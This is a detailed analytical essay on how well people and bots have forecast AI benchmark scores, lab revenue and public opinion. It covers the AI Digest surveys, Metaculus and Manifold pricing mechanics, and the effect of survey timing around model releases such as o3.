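The survey's worst forecast was for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome.

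Respondents might have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would be much lower. Epoch AI checked the 33 written rationales and found that nine clearly referred to annualised revenue and two to the full year. The forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra, who finished third on the leaderboard, misread the question. But Cotra explains on Planned Obsolescence that the mistake made no difference, because the $17 billion forecast came from multiplying the survey's starting figure by a growth rate.

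That starting figure, $4.7 billion, was also too low because it used months-old numbers for OpenAI. Epoch AI puts the figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, still far short of the result. The better baseline closes less than a quarter of the gap, and the rest is because respondents underestimated how fast the companies would grow.

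The survey couldn't record people changing their minds. Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) kept the same question open through 2025. In February its estimate was $15.7 billion, almost the same as the survey's. By August it was $29.9 billion, close to the final answer, although only 13 people had forecast.

By contrast, respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem, and in late 2024 about 0.4% named computers or advancing technology. The median respondent expected 2% by the end of 2025, but the outcome was about 0.6%. Epoch AI suspects that people picked a small round number. Those who forecast more than 5% tended to expect job losses or fear of AI to push the subject up the list, which largely didn't happen.

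### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but they were no more accurate. They averaged -0.014 on the benchmark questions, against +0.059 for the later group, on a leaderboard scale where higher is better and most of the range runs from about -6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

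Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, so these results give no reason to prefer one date over another. The AI Futures Project notes that the median respondent expected it in 2030 and that the group's benchmark forecasts held up, which would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. People with different timelines may have forecast the benchmarks equally well partly because timelines depend on more than benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose timelines differ by decades largely because they disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards high-level machine intelligence.

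The organisers' own scenario, *AI 2027*, also predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%.

### Were the forecasters about right?

The AI Futures Project judged the combined forecast "about right on benchmarks". This is generous, since three of the five medians missed by more than a little, but it is partly justified. About 81% of the valid 80% intervals on the five benchmarks contained the outcome, almost exactly the right share, though the figure for OSWorld may predate a correction to its outcome. The crowd also did better on FrontierMath than Epoch AI's own analyst, who predicted in May 2025, with several more months of evidence, that the best score would clearly pass 50%.

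The FrontierMath median of 40% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines answers from before OpenAI announced o3, which were about 30 points too low, with later answers, which were about 10 points too high. The median therefore depended on how many people answered in each period. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%, but the error doubled when the outcome was later corrected to 72.6%.

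A bigger problem is how little evidence five questions provide. As with the AI questions in the 2022 tournament, the outcomes were related, and Epoch AI suggests that the scores may reflect a single underlying capability. If each question's error has the same variance and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, then the average error over $n$ questions is as informative as the average over

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

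independent questions. With five questions and a correlation of 0.5 (an illustrative value, since nobody can estimate it from one year), $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 5/3, or about 1.7. At 0.8 it is about 1.2. In other words, 2025 supplied something like one or two tests of the forecasters' judgement. Had the companies released their strongest models a few months earlier, all five outcomes would probably have been higher together.

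The direction of the errors is weak evidence too. Four of the five outcomes were above the median forecast, but even if the medians were perfect and the questions independent, at least four of the five would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time. Correlation between the questions makes that more common. The 2025 results are consistent with a well-calibrated crowd, and also with one that was moderately too cautious but happened to make only small errors that year.

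### The 2026 survey

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran the survey again for 2026, with answers due by 25 January. The questions, again all optional, cover benchmark scores, AI companies' revenue, coding uplift (how much AI speeds up programmers' work) and public opinion. Two questions replace single benchmarks with broader measures of progress.

One question asks how fast METR's time horizon is growing. Each time a model sets a new record, the method fits a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizons of all record-setting models from the previous 12 months, plotted against their release dates. If the slope is $b$ per month, the doubling time is $\ln 2 / b$ months. A line through several models is less sensitive to one odd measurement than the latest record is.

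The other question uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. In January 2026, it included 37 benchmarks, the top score was 154, and the trend was about 15.5 points a year. The units have no natural meaning, which makes the question harder to answer by intuition, but the index is unlikely to hit a ceiling mid-year.

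AI Digest doesn't appear to have published the median answers for 2026, so outsiders can't yet tell which results would surprise that year's respondents. It published the 2025 medians in May of that year, well before the outcomes were known. The nearest substitutes for the 2026 medians are forecasts that individuals published and prediction markets that copied the survey's questions. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts on Planned Obsolescence on 14 January, before the survey closed.

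| Measure | Start of 2026 | Cotra's median for the end of 2026 | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | About 12 hours by early March |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 154 | 169 | Above 166 in October |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion in July, without xAI |

The time horizon forecast looked too low within weeks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months after the previous record. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Growth from 4 hours 49 minutes to 24 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about 5.2 months. On Manifold's market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, one trader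 calculated that the survey's method gave 3.7 months as of Opus 4.6, and by early March the market's median was just under 4 months. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities had also become harder to measure. The final doubling time may therefore depend on a few very uncertain estimates.

The capabilities index has been much less dramatic. In October Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, while two other models shared the lead (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Starting from 154 and adding 15.5 points a year gives about 166.5 for late October, so the index was roughly on its old trend. Traders had expected more. In April the odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. Two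 newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, topped the index in November (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

An index can stay on trend while one of its component benchmarks rises much faster. Cotra estimated that an index score of 169 corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath, excluding its hardest tier, but expected the FrontierMath score to be a little lower, perhaps 80%. Todd reports that AI systems reached 94% by September, while the index was still below 169. Cotra's forecasts would therefore look far too cautious to someone who considered only FrontierMath, but not to someone who considered only the index. Epoch AI also adopted a new statistical method for the index during the year, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*.

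Revenue is again running ahead of expectations. Cotra's $110 billion forecast already assumed growth of about 3.6 times, and OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly reached that total by July, even without xAI's revenue. The two companies' figures aren't fully comparable, however. Epoch AI notes that when customers buy through a cloud provider, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the whole amount.

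Coding uplift is the hardest of these measures to estimate. A METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 4 times as fast on average. A forecaster who is right about the technology could still be far off, depending on which kind of evidence decides the outcome.

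The survey measures public opinion with a YouGov poll instead of Gallup's question. The score is the share of Americans who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks minus the share who think the opposite. The last result before the survey was -11 points. The odds on Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* had a median of about -14, which suggested a slight worsening. If YouGov runs no comparable poll in the second half of the year, the question won't count.

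The 2026 questions settle on 31 December 2026, and Lifland again has the final say. Lifland may also count models released in 2026 but not tested until January, so some final scores could arrive a few weeks into the new year.

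## Benchmark questions on forecasting platforms

AI Digest's respondents answered in January and could not revise their forecasts later in the year. On a forecasting platform, a question usually stays open for months, and people can join, revise their forecasts or drop out during that time. The platform turns the current forecasts into a single number and keeps a dated history of it. Metaculus asks people for probabilities and combines them. Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi run markets where traders bet on the outcome and the price serves as the probability.

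### How each platform gets its number

On a yes-or-no question, each Metaculus user enters a probability. The headline figure, the community prediction, is the median of these forecasts, with recent ones counting for more. On a numeric question, such as a benchmark score, users enter probability distributions, and the community prediction is a weighted average of them, so it is wide when forecasters disagree. A forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it, and later changes don't affect the community prediction for earlier days.

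The community prediction can change when forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Metaculus' help pages give the example of a five-day question on which Alex forecasts 80% throughout. Bailey forecasts 60% and withdraws after the third day, and Cedar joins on the second day with 20%. The community prediction over the five days is 70%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 50%. One arrival matters less on a question with hundreds of forecasters, but many benchmark questions have only a few dozen. LEAP reduces this problem by using a standing panel.

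Metaculus scores forecasts with the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the values listed in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* fit the formula

$$B = 100\,(1 - s),$$

where $s$ is the surprise in bits. A forecast of 50% always scores 0. A forecast of 80% scores +68 if the event happens and −132 if it doesn't. Metaculus doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% or above 99.9%, so no yes-or-no outcome can carry more than about 10 bits. On numeric questions it adds a thin flat layer to every distribution, which keeps each value in the range at least a hundredth as likely as a flat distribution would make it. These limits stop one bad forecast from wrecking someone's total, but they also hide how shocked a very confident forecaster was.

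The final score is an average over the whole time the question was open, measured to the second. A forecast that stood for an hour counts for 1/24 as much as one that stood for a day, so forecasters benefit from reacting quickly to news, while survey respondents get no reward for doing so.

Metaculus also runs tournaments with cash prizes. Each forecaster's share of the money is proportional to the square of their total score relative to other forecasters. Metaculus calls this essentially proper if a tournament has enough independent questions, which would be hard to achieve with a set of benchmark questions. The organised benchmark questions have mostly been in Metaculus's themed question series, which have leaderboards but no prizes.

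In a prediction market, a "Yes" share pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 0.33, a trader who thinks the chance is 45% expects to gain 0.12 on each share, so they buy, which pushes the price up. The price stops moving when nobody with money to spare thinks it is worth trading. Traders profit by correcting wrong prices, and those who stake more have more influence on the price.

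A market's history of trades and prices contains less information about individuals than a list of forecasts does. Someone who bought at 33% thought the chance was higher than that, but they might have thought it was 35% or 90%. The price doesn't show how widely the traders disagreed.

Manifold's traders use a play currency called mana (Ṁ), and new users can get Ṁ1,000 to start. Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), they handle billions of dollars a month, and more bettors make a market more accurate. But the organised sets of benchmark questions appear to be on Metaculus and Manifold.

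### Reading the forecast for a particular day

Anyone can look up what a running forecast was on the day before a release. This is a major advantage over the 2022 tournament, which has no day-before forecast for the Olympiad result.

In one Manifold market, which copies an AI Digest question, traders forecast the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026. Manifold divides the possible scores into eight ranges and gives a price for each. Adding the prices of all the ranges above a threshold gives the market's probability that the score will reach it.

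| Highest score in 2026 | 25 March | 19 April |
|---|---|---|
| 160 or more | 94% | 97% |
| 165 or more | 83% | 91% |
| 170 or more | 62% | 73% |
| 175 or more | 33% | 45% |
| 180 or more | 14% | 19% |
| 185 or more | 7% | 8% |

The median rose from about 172 to about 174. Traders became more optimistic about the middle of the range, while their view of the extreme scores hardly changed.

No model set a new record on the index between those two dates, so the rise from 33% to 45% wasn't a response to a new top score. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, at 158.6. The next record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 161.7 and came out on 23 April, four days after the second reading. Traders may have been reacting to other news, or a few people may have moved the price, since the market grew only from 24 traders to 28 and from Ṁ20,000 of trading to Ṁ28,000.

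The April price looks like a mistake so far. Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year would take the score from about 155 in December 2025 to about 169 at the end of 2026. Reaching 175 would take a gain about 1.4 times as large, and the top score was still below 169 in September. If the year ends below 175, that outcome will have a surprise of 0.6 bits under the March prices and 0.9 bits under the April ones. A running forecast can therefore get worse over time, and a reader who compares the outcome only with the latest price would miss that.

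### One threshold or many

Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* attracted 293 forecasters and resolved No. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. A question with a single threshold can reveal little beyond whether the score passes it.

Take two invented forecasters, both of whom gave a 5% chance of a score above 85%.

| Chance of a score above | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
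|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 99% |
| 40% | 50% | 95% |
| 55% | 25% | 85% |
| 70% | 12% | 50% |
| 85% | 5% | 5% |

A and B get the same score on the Metaculus question, and both look like good forecasters there, since the No outcome carries less than 0.1 bits of surprise for each. But A's median forecast was 40%, almost exactly right, and B's was 70%. A gave a 75% chance to a score of 55% or lower and B gave it 15%, so the outcome carries about 0.4 bits of surprise for A and 2.7 bits for B.

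Each row of the table gives one point on a forecaster's distribution, and the difference between the probabilities in adjacent rows is the probability that the result falls between their thresholds. Five well-placed thresholds are enough to tell A from B. Thresholds are most useful near the middle of what people expect, and 85% was probably too high. A commenter on the Metaculus page estimated the error rate at about 10%. If that means a tenth of the problems have faulty answers, a model would have needed to solve nearly all the sound ones to reach 85%.

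If the event in a yes-or-no question hasn't happened, its probability should fall as the deadline approaches, because less time is left. A drop from 10% in June to 1% in December might reflect no change in anyone's view of AI. A question that asks for the best score by a date has less of this problem, though forecasts should still get narrower as the date approaches.

Manifold's eight ranges work as a series of thresholds, and their prices add up to about 100% because they belong to one market. Separate questions have no such guarantee. Metaculus says the medians in its question groups don't have to add up to 100%, even when only one outcome can happen. Manifold also has a long list of yes-or-no questions about AI in 2026, including whether the index, FrontierMath scores and METR's time horizon will reach various levels. If traders priced reaching 175 higher than reaching 170, only another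 trader looking for a profit would correct it.

Ranges lose detail at the ends. The top range in the index market starts at 185 and has no upper limit, so scores of 186 and 210 would both be about 3.8 bits of surprise under the March prices. Metaculus' numeric questions avoid this when the scale is wide enough, because they store the whole probability curve. On its question about the best score before 2026 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, 54 forecasters had a median of 51.9%, with the middle half of the distribution between 40.1% and 62.5%.

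### What weakens the record

Many markets have so little trading that their prices hardly represent anyone's opinion. Manifold's *Which LLM Maker will have the largest Emotional Intelligence Benchmark Elo Score* had one trader and Ṁ109 in volume. Five of its seven answers stood at exactly 5%, which looks more like a starting value than a forecast. If one of those five wins, the calculated surprise of 4.3 bits will hardly reflect what anyone expected.

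Prices for unlikely outcomes can be inaccurate in busier markets too. On 19 April, traders in the index market still gave a 1.8% chance that the highest score would be below 155, although the record was already well above that and only a revision could have lowered it. Few people would bother to correct the price, because betting against that outcome meant tying up Ṁ98 for more than eight months to win less than Ṁ2.

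A bet in Manifold's market on METR's doubling time was similarly lopsided. One trader offered to bet at 7% that the doubling time would be under three months. Another bet Ṁ12,000 against this, more than a quarter of the market's total volume of Ṁ41,000, and stood to win only about Ṁ900. The price could stay at 7% although the two plainly disagreed. It later rose to 18%, so either the evidence had changed or the Ṁ12,000 had been holding the price down.

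People have less reason to correct a price when they bet play money, and a platform can also change what that money is worth. Manifold briefly ran sweepstakes markets, whose winnings users could turn into cash, alongside its ordinary ones, but shut them down in early 2025. One of its questions, *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, was about RE-Bench scores by the end of that year. Manifold settled the cash version at a partial value and let the play-money version continue, so the record of real-money bets ends months before the answer.

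Copying is a problem on platforms that ask for probabilities. The community prediction beats most individuals, so a forecaster can do fairly well by repeating it. Copying doesn't work on prediction markets, because a trader who agrees with the market price expects no profit from trading.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measured how much seeing a market price helps forecasters on ForecastBench. On the benchmark's market questions, forecasters see a price from a platform such as Manifold or Metaculus, taken ten days before their answers are due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they had seen. On an index where always answering 50% earns 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.9. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of a market price on 67%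 of its forecasts. Dominus points out that this doesn't show how the forecasts were made, because outside entrants don't publish their prompts, and a model could have used the price it was given or looked up a newer one.

Forecasters who copy the median make it harder to move, though copying doesn't shift it. Suppose 11 people have a median forecast of 30%, ten more copy it, and news then comes out that would justify 60%. With only the original 11, six would have to update for the median to reach 60%. With the copies included, all 11 would have to, unless some of the copiers also react. The count of 21 also overstates how many people thought about the question.

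Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, to try to keep it from influencing forecasters. In many tournaments the hidden period is long, and forecasts made during it can count for half or even all of a forecaster's coverage, which measures how much of the question's lifetime they took part in. The opening forecasts are therefore better evidence of independent opinion than later ones, though they come from fewer people and miss later news.

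Old forecasts have a similar slowing effect. A forecast entered in March and then forgotten still counts toward the community prediction in November, though recency weighting reduces its influence. Metaculus has also added a button for confirming old forecasts, described in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*. Without a confirmation, nobody can tell whether an unchanged forecast still reflects the person's opinion or has been neglected. The 293 people on the FrontierMath question include everyone who ever forecast on it, and far fewer may have had an active view on its last day.

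Some questions also attract far more forecasters than others. The yes-or-no FrontierMath question drew more than five times as many as the Humanity's Last Exam question, although the Humanity's Last Exam question recorded a full distribution. Metaculus' question on the best score on the hard part of QuALITY by 2030 had 11 forecasters. The AI Digest question behind Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?* had 15 traders and a median near 40%. People tend to choose questions that interest them, so the best-known benchmarks get the best forecasts, and there may be no useful forecast to compare with a jump on an obscure benchmark.

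### Organised series of benchmark questions

Metaculus has grouped some of its benchmark questions into series. The largest, *AI Technical Benchmarks*, has 66 questions on tests such as ImageNet (image classification), MATH, QuALITY and WikiText (predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles). Harvard's AI Safety Student Team wrote a newer series, *AI Benchmarks*, inspired by Eli Lifland's earlier work. It ran from March 2024 to January 2025 without prize money and covered GPQA (graduate-level science questions), InterCode (interactive coding) and GAIA (tasks for AI assistants).

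Neither series seems to have produced a published comparison of its forecasts with the results. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) shows why such a comparison takes effort. The question opened on 4 July 2022, days after Google published Minerva, and asked 60 forecasters for the best score on several future dates. This is a good design because the same group forecast the benchmark's whole path. Metaculus closed the question on 29 June 2025, aimed to resolve it two months later, and left it marked as awaiting resolution. Someone has to look up the record score for each date before the forecasts are useful.

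Manifold's copies of the AI Digest questions are better organised because they use AI Digest's rules. They include markets on the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 and on RE-Bench. The same question can therefore have a survey median, a Metaculus history and a Manifold price. On the 2025 revenue question, Metaculus' estimate moved close to the outcome during the year, which shows the value of a running forecast.

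### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast well enough to keep such records themselves. Metaculus ran a tournament from January to April 2026 in which 173 bots answered 297 questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. The team of the ten best bots finished 1.25 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025 the gap had been 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, the bots in 2025 gave the actual outcome about 14% less probability than the professionals did, and in 2026 they gave it about 2.5% less. The bots were ahead on numeric questions, the type that suits benchmark scores, but there were only 21 of those.

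The questions covered subjects from elections to Tesla's deliveries, with AI as one category among many, so these results don't show how well bots forecast benchmarks. Bots might be worse at benchmarks than at other subjects. Metaculus tells its own bots in their prompt that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sensible advice for wars and elections, but it could make forecasts too low for a benchmark where scores rise every few months.

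Ongoing human forecasts can also record surprise about AI forecasting systems. In July 2026 Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance that a bot would win that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems took the top two places, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), so the bot win was a surprise of 2.7 bits.

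AI forecasters are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Astral Codex Ten's author tried one from the company FutureSearch, which took five minutes and $8 to answer a question. At that price, forecasting a question every day for a year would cost about $2,900 and leave no stale entries. Nobody appears to keep an organised record of benchmark forecasts this way yet. Metaculus leaves bots out of the community prediction by default, so its main figure still comes from humans, but market prices have no such filter. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If machines trade on that scale, market prices partly reflect AI forecasts.

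A model's prediction of a benchmark result is a reliable test of forecasting only if the result was published after the model's training cut-off, the date at which its training text ends. If that text includes the best FrontierMath score in 2025, 40.7%, the model's "forecast" for 2025 is recall. Telling it to ignore what it knows is no more reliable than telling a person to. Metaculus' *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* notes that many studies tested bots on past questions, and that critics have doubted the results because the answers could have leaked. Metaculus' own tournaments use live questions, whose outcomes nobody knows when the questions open.

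In principle, a model whose training ended before a result could still forecast it without hindsight, which people who know the result cannot do. For example, researchers could ask such a model today to forecast 2025 results on FrontierMath. But the model must have no access to web search, or only to pages from before the result, and its makers must not have added newer text in later rounds of training. Outsiders can rarely check either condition, so a forecast with a timestamp from before the result is much stronger evidence.

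An early cut-off also leaves a model with outdated information. A model whose training ended in late 2024 would treat 2% as the best FrontierMath score unless someone gave it recent news. Whoever runs a year-long record must therefore either keep one model and feed it news or switch to each new model as it comes out. Switching probably gives better forecasts, but a jump in the record might then come from the new model rather than from anything that happened to the benchmark. Running the old and new models side by side for a few weeks would show how much of the jump was due to the switch.

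## When the forecast was made, and what forecasters had been told

A platform keeps its forecast for every past day, but a survey's median combines answers that people gave on different days, sometimes weeks apart. During those weeks AI companies release new models, and the figures in the survey's background notes go out of date. Any surprise calculated from the median therefore depends partly on when people answered and on what the organisers had shown them.

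### Date, window and baseline

The date of a forecast is the day the forecaster submitted or last confirmed it. Readers often know only the day the survey closed or the day the organisers published the results, and these can be much later. When the results of LEAP's Wave 8 came out on 2 June 2026, the oldest forecasts were six weeks old. Six weeks is a long time on some questions. Cotra's forecast of METR's time horizon, for example, was quickly outdated.

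A forecast is nearly useless for measuring surprise without its date. At one point, traders in a Manifold market on the best FrontierMath score of 2025 gave a 57% chance to a score below 35% and only 9% to the range from 40% to 45%, where the result fell. That would be 3.5 bits of surprise. But how to interpret those prices depends on whether traders set them in June or in the last week of December, when almost no time was left for a better model to appear. Manifold's history gives the date, but people who copy the number into a slide or a news story usually leave it out.

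The survey window is the number of days between the opening and the closing of a survey. If important news arrives during it, the median mixes people who knew the news with people who didn't. How much damage this does depends mostly on the share $f$ of answers that came in after the news. Suppose the news is so good that every later answer ends up above the combined median. If $f$ is less than one half, the combined median is then the value that a share

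$$\frac{0.5}{1-f}$$

of the early answers fall below. With 10% late answers, this is the early group's 56th percentile, which is hardly different from its median. With 30% it is the 71st percentile. Once most answers are late, the combined median moves into the late group, and if all the early answers are below it, it is the value that a share $1 - 0.5/f$ of the late answers fall below.

Many forecasters start from the baseline and add the growth they expect. If the baseline is too low, their forecast will be too low even if they are right about the growth, and the result will look surprising because the starting point was wrong. The answer options in a market can also affect forecasts. Manifold's FrontierMath market had new ranges because AI had "already exceeded expectations" on the benchmark, so anyone reading the options could tell that scores were higher than expected.

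### The o3 announcement

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, three weeks after AI Digest opened its survey for 2025 and a month before the survey closed. Until then, the best FrontierMath score had been 2%. AI Digest guessed that o3 scored 24%, after allowing for how much the model cost to run. According to the AI Futures Project, 138 of the 413 people on the final leaderboard answered before the announcement and 275 after it.

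Epoch AI gives the errors of the two groups' medians as "around 30%" and "around 10%", which must mean percentage points. An early median 30% lower than 40.7% in relative terms would be 28.5%, but Binksmith and colleagues report that o3's score of 24% had already beaten the early median by the end of 2024.

| Who answered | People on the leaderboard | Median FrontierMath forecast | Error against 40.7% |
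|---|---|---|---|
| Before o3 | 138 | About 11% | About 30 points too low |
| After o3 | 275 | About 51% | About 10 points too high |
| Everyone | 413 | 40% | 0.7 points too low |

The combined median was almost exactly right, though neither group's median was close. About two thirds of the answers were late, from people who had seen o3, and nearly all the early ones were presumably below 40%. By the formula above, the combined median was therefore roughly the late group's 25th percentile. The split may have been slightly different for the FrontierMath question, which only 353 people answered. The combined median matched the result because the survey happened to have the right proportion of early and late answers.

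A different mailing schedule would have changed the survey's median forecast for FrontierMath, even if the forecasters had held exactly the same views. If AI Digest had closed the survey on 19 December, the median would have been about 11%, the survey's largest error on any benchmark. If it had opened the survey on 21 December, the median would have been about 51%, a modest overestimate. If only a quarter of the answers had come in after the announcement, the combined median would have been about the 67th percentile of the early answers, probably far below 40%.

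The early group had to forecast the end of 2025 from what it knew in early December 2024, and was surprised when a single announcement beat its median forecast within three weeks. But most of the surprise was about December 2024. The rise from 2% to 40.7% is 4.3 doublings, and 3.6 of them came from the step from 2% to 24%. Measured this way, about four fifths of what looks like progress on FrontierMath in 2025 had happened before the year began. The late group's 10-point overestimate is better evidence of how progress during 2025 compared with expectations.

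The two groups were also different people, so the 40-point gap between them does not precisely measure how far o3 changed minds. For example, followers of a particular researcher might all have answered in the same week. This probably doesn't account for much of the gap, since only the later respondents could see a score of 24%.

Pooling can also make forecasters look better calibrated than they were. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the 80% intervals contained the outcome, close to the ideal 80%. If the intervals were divided between the early and late groups in the same proportions as the leaderboard, the pooled figure could combine hypothetical rates of 90% for the late group and 50% for the early group.

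Late respondents also had an advantage in the rankings, so AI Digest sensibly ranked the two groups separately as well. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st overall but 8th among the people who answered before o3, so 7 early respondents and 33 late ones finished ahead of Kokotajlo. That is 5% of the early group and 12% of the late group, which means late respondents were more than twice as likely to finish in the top 40. Early respondents could still rank high, as Cotra came third after registering forecasts on 13 December, a week before o3 was announced.

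### A result that arrived before the survey closed

LEAP's Wave 8 was open from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked for the longest 80% time horizon that any AI model would reach by the end of the year. An 80% time horizon is shorter than the more common 50% one because it requires the AI to succeed more often. Neither horizon measures how long the AI itself works, which is usually several times less, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

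The baseline was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The public's median was already too low, with nearly eight months of the year left.

The median expert expected 1.18 doublings between 20 April and the end of December, or about one every seven months. The increase from 1.5 hours to 3 hours 6 minutes is 1.05 doublings, so nearly 90% of the growth that the median expert expected over more than eight months appeared in 18 days.

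Far fewer answers could have come in after the news here than in AI Digest's survey. If panelists answered at an even rate, about 18% of them did so from 8 May onward, and the combined median would be at most the 61st percentile of the earlier answers. A rush before the deadline could raise this share. The medians also suggest that few panelists had taken the news into account. Rising from 3.1 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year would mean doubling about once every five years, which is an odd forecast for a measure that had just doubled.

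If some panelists reacted to the news, they probably raised their forecasts, so the median before the news would have been lower than 3.4 hours and the surprise larger. The timing can only have made these forecasters look more accurate, whereas the news led people who answered AI Digest's survey after o3 to overestimate.

Still, Wave 8 doesn't show how surprising the Mythos result was on the day it came out. The question was about the end of December, and a panelist might have expected one big jump in 2026 without any idea of the month. The final surprise will depend on the year's best model, and the 8 May result only sets a minimum.

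Panelists also forecast when an AI would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours. The median expert gave 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The low baseline probably explains little of why these dates are so late. At one doubling every seven months, a time horizon that starts at 1.5 hours in April 2026 reaches 8 hours in about September 2027. Starting from the Mythos figure brings this forward to about March 2027. The experts' median is years later than either date, so they must have expected progress to slow down sharply after 2026.

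### A release inside the window, and a test of 15 problems

The question on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark whose makers keep adding new problems, looks like one of the clearest misses in LEAP's Wave 4 and for the panel as a whole. When *LiveCodeBench Pro* came out in June 2025, the best model solved none of the hard problems. In Wave 4, the median expert forecast a best score on these problems of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, reaching the experts' median for 2030 about five years early.

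The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* says GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro "since the survey closed". The survey closed on 20 December 2025, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives the model's release date as 11 December, so panelists who answered in the last ten days could have read about it and even used it. The score may well have come after the survey closed, though OpenAI's announcement lists no score on LiveCodeBench Pro and the institute gives no exact date for the 33%.

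A panelist could have learned little about coding from the release. OpenAI reported a rise from 50.8% to 55.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, and from 76.3% to 80% on SWE-bench Verified. The gain was much larger on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, from 17.6% to 52.9%. Someone who read the announcement carefully would have had reason to raise a forecast of 14% a little, but no obvious reason to raise it to 33%. The late answers therefore probably distorted this median less than their dates suggest. As in Wave 8, any effect would have made the experts' forecasts look more accurate than they were before the news.

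The small size of the test is a bigger problem for measuring surprise. One reader commented on the institute's post that the hard set contained only 15 problems when panelists answered. The top four models had each solved one problem, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, since each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points.

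Luck alone can produce a fair part of such a difference. Suppose a model has a 14% chance of solving each hard problem, independently of the others. The number it solves follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of five or more out of 15 is

$$\sum_{k=5}^{15}\binom{15}{k}\,0.14^k\,0.86^{15-k} \approx 0.048,$$

or about 1 in 21. For a model with a 20% chance on each problem, it is about 1 in 6. The state of the art is also the best result of many models, and more attempts mean more chances of a lucky one. If five models with a 14% chance on each problem all took the test, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them solved five or more would be about 22%. In reality the models face the same problems, so their results aren't independent and the true figure would be lower.

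The commenter concluded that GPT-5.2 was less of an advance than it appears from the individual scores, because it added only two problems to the three that earlier models had solved between them. This is partly right, since a score of 1 out of 15 is a poor measure of what a model can do, which made the starting point uncertain. But the question was about the best single system, and what four models can solve together is a looser standard. A model that solves five problems when each of its rivals solved one is probably much better, though 15 problems are too few to show how much.

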